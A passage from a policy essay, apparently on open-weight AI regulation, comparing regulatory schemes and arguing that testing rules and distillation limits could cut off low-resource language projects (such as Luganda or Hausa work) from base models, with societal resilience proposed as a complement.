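| EU AI Act | No duties or light ones | Documentation, partly waived if open-source | Tests and incident reports above 10²⁵ operations |
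| White House framework, as reported | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anthropic's mandatory tests | Exempt | Depends on the capability line | Tested before release |
| Özcan and colleagues' tiers | Open | Open unless it exceeds a threshold | Verified access or sandbox if it exceeds one |
| Tse and colleagues' framework | Outside its main scope | Lighter measures if well behind the leaders | Green, yellow or red zone |
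| Manhattan Institute's safe harbour | No new duty | Possible scheduled release | Scheduled release after tests |

Most of these schemes are weakest in the middle column. Tse and colleagues choose which models to cover by their distance from the leaders, but a model's danger does not depend on that distance. If the length of hacking task that models can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months, a laptop model that stays a year behind the leader will handle tasks about a sixth as long. When the leader can handle 60-hour tasks, the laptop model will handle ten-hour ones. It would still be well behind the leader, but it could do what had alarmed people a year earlier. A fixed threshold based on tests of particular abilities would deal with this better.

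### Sparing small models and closing their bases

A rule can exempt every language project and still harm most of them, because they depend on models released by other developers. A team that adapts Gemma to Luganda, for example, needs Google to keep publishing Gemma. If testing requirements, legal risk or export licensing lead developers to stop releasing models, the Luganda team will eventually have no recent model to build on, even though its own work remains legal.

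Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* shows how common this dependence is. It describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are language models. Of the 40 language models whose developers say how they are building them, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 are trained from scratch, and four combine both approaches. So 23 of the 40 would lose at least part of their foundation if new open models stopped appearing. Volunteer groups, which have less money than these state-backed projects, are probably more dependent on open models.

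Projects could keep the models they already have, but they would miss future improvements like Qwen's recent gains on African mathematics questions. A team would have to achieve similar gains using its own data, which is unlikely with only a few hundred million tokens.

The harm to language projects depends on which models a rule keeps from being openly released. These projects mostly build on models with one to 30 billion parameters, which a test requirement that applied only to models like Kimi K3 would not affect. The requirement could still restrict access to very large models that are useful as teachers, meaning that their outputs help train smaller models. Cohere used DeepSeek-V3 in this way for Tiny Aya. If the next DeepSeek model were available only through a server, its owner could forbid such use in the terms of service.

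A crackdown on distillation carries a similar risk. Amodei targets industrial operations that copy a competitor's best abilities. The industry letter accepts action against unlawful copying but warns against restricting the technique as a whole. Legislators could distinguish unlawful copying from legitimate distillation by purpose and scale. A team that collects 50,000 answers in Wolof poses little threat to a company's lead, but a badly drafted law might still cover its work.

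Testing can also be expensive. OpenAI's worst-case test assumed an attacker with more than a million dollars for computing. A company might pay that for a flagship product, but perhaps not for a four-billion-parameter model that it gives away. A regulator could let a developer test the largest laptop-sized model in a family thoroughly and publish the smaller ones after a short check, provided that they had the same training data and methods. The developer would have to test a smaller model separately if it was trained on a stronger model's outputs. Exempting models by measured capability would protect the supply of base models better than exempting named languages, because base models are seldom made for a particular language project.

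### Investing in resilience instead

If small models cannot be recalled, a government can still try to make them less useful to attackers. Tse and colleagues call this societal resilience and give examples such as stronger computer security, teaching people to recognise manipulation, and requiring companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen orders. DNA screening and filters for Hausa scam messages have the advantage of working whichever model was used, or if none was.

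Resilience measures place no burden on language projects and may bring them work, since filters for languages such as Hausa have to be built. They also address the harms that small models are most likely to cause. The British cyber agency said that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the recent AI-assisted attacks it had seen. Similarly, a bank can delay a suspicious transfer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the message that led to it.

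Resilience is much less convincing as the only protection against a pandemic. Amodei's argument about vaccines applies here, because a defence that takes years comes too late against a weapon that takes weeks. Tse and colleagues likewise say the benefit depends on defenders adapting faster than open models improve. Resilience is also uneven. In their framework, a society with better defences can safely accept a more capable model, but a developer cannot restrict published weights to such societies. Weights released in California or Beijing reach a clinic in northern Nigeria the same day, and the clinic may have neither a security team nor a scam filter in its patients' language.

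The places with the most to gain from small language models are often the least prepared for misuse of larger ones. Funding to patch clinic computers, train Hausa-speaking moderators and screen DNA orders would help them whatever the US and Chinese governments decide about open weights. For models that could help someone start a pandemic, testing before release is still the better protection, because the release cannot be undone.
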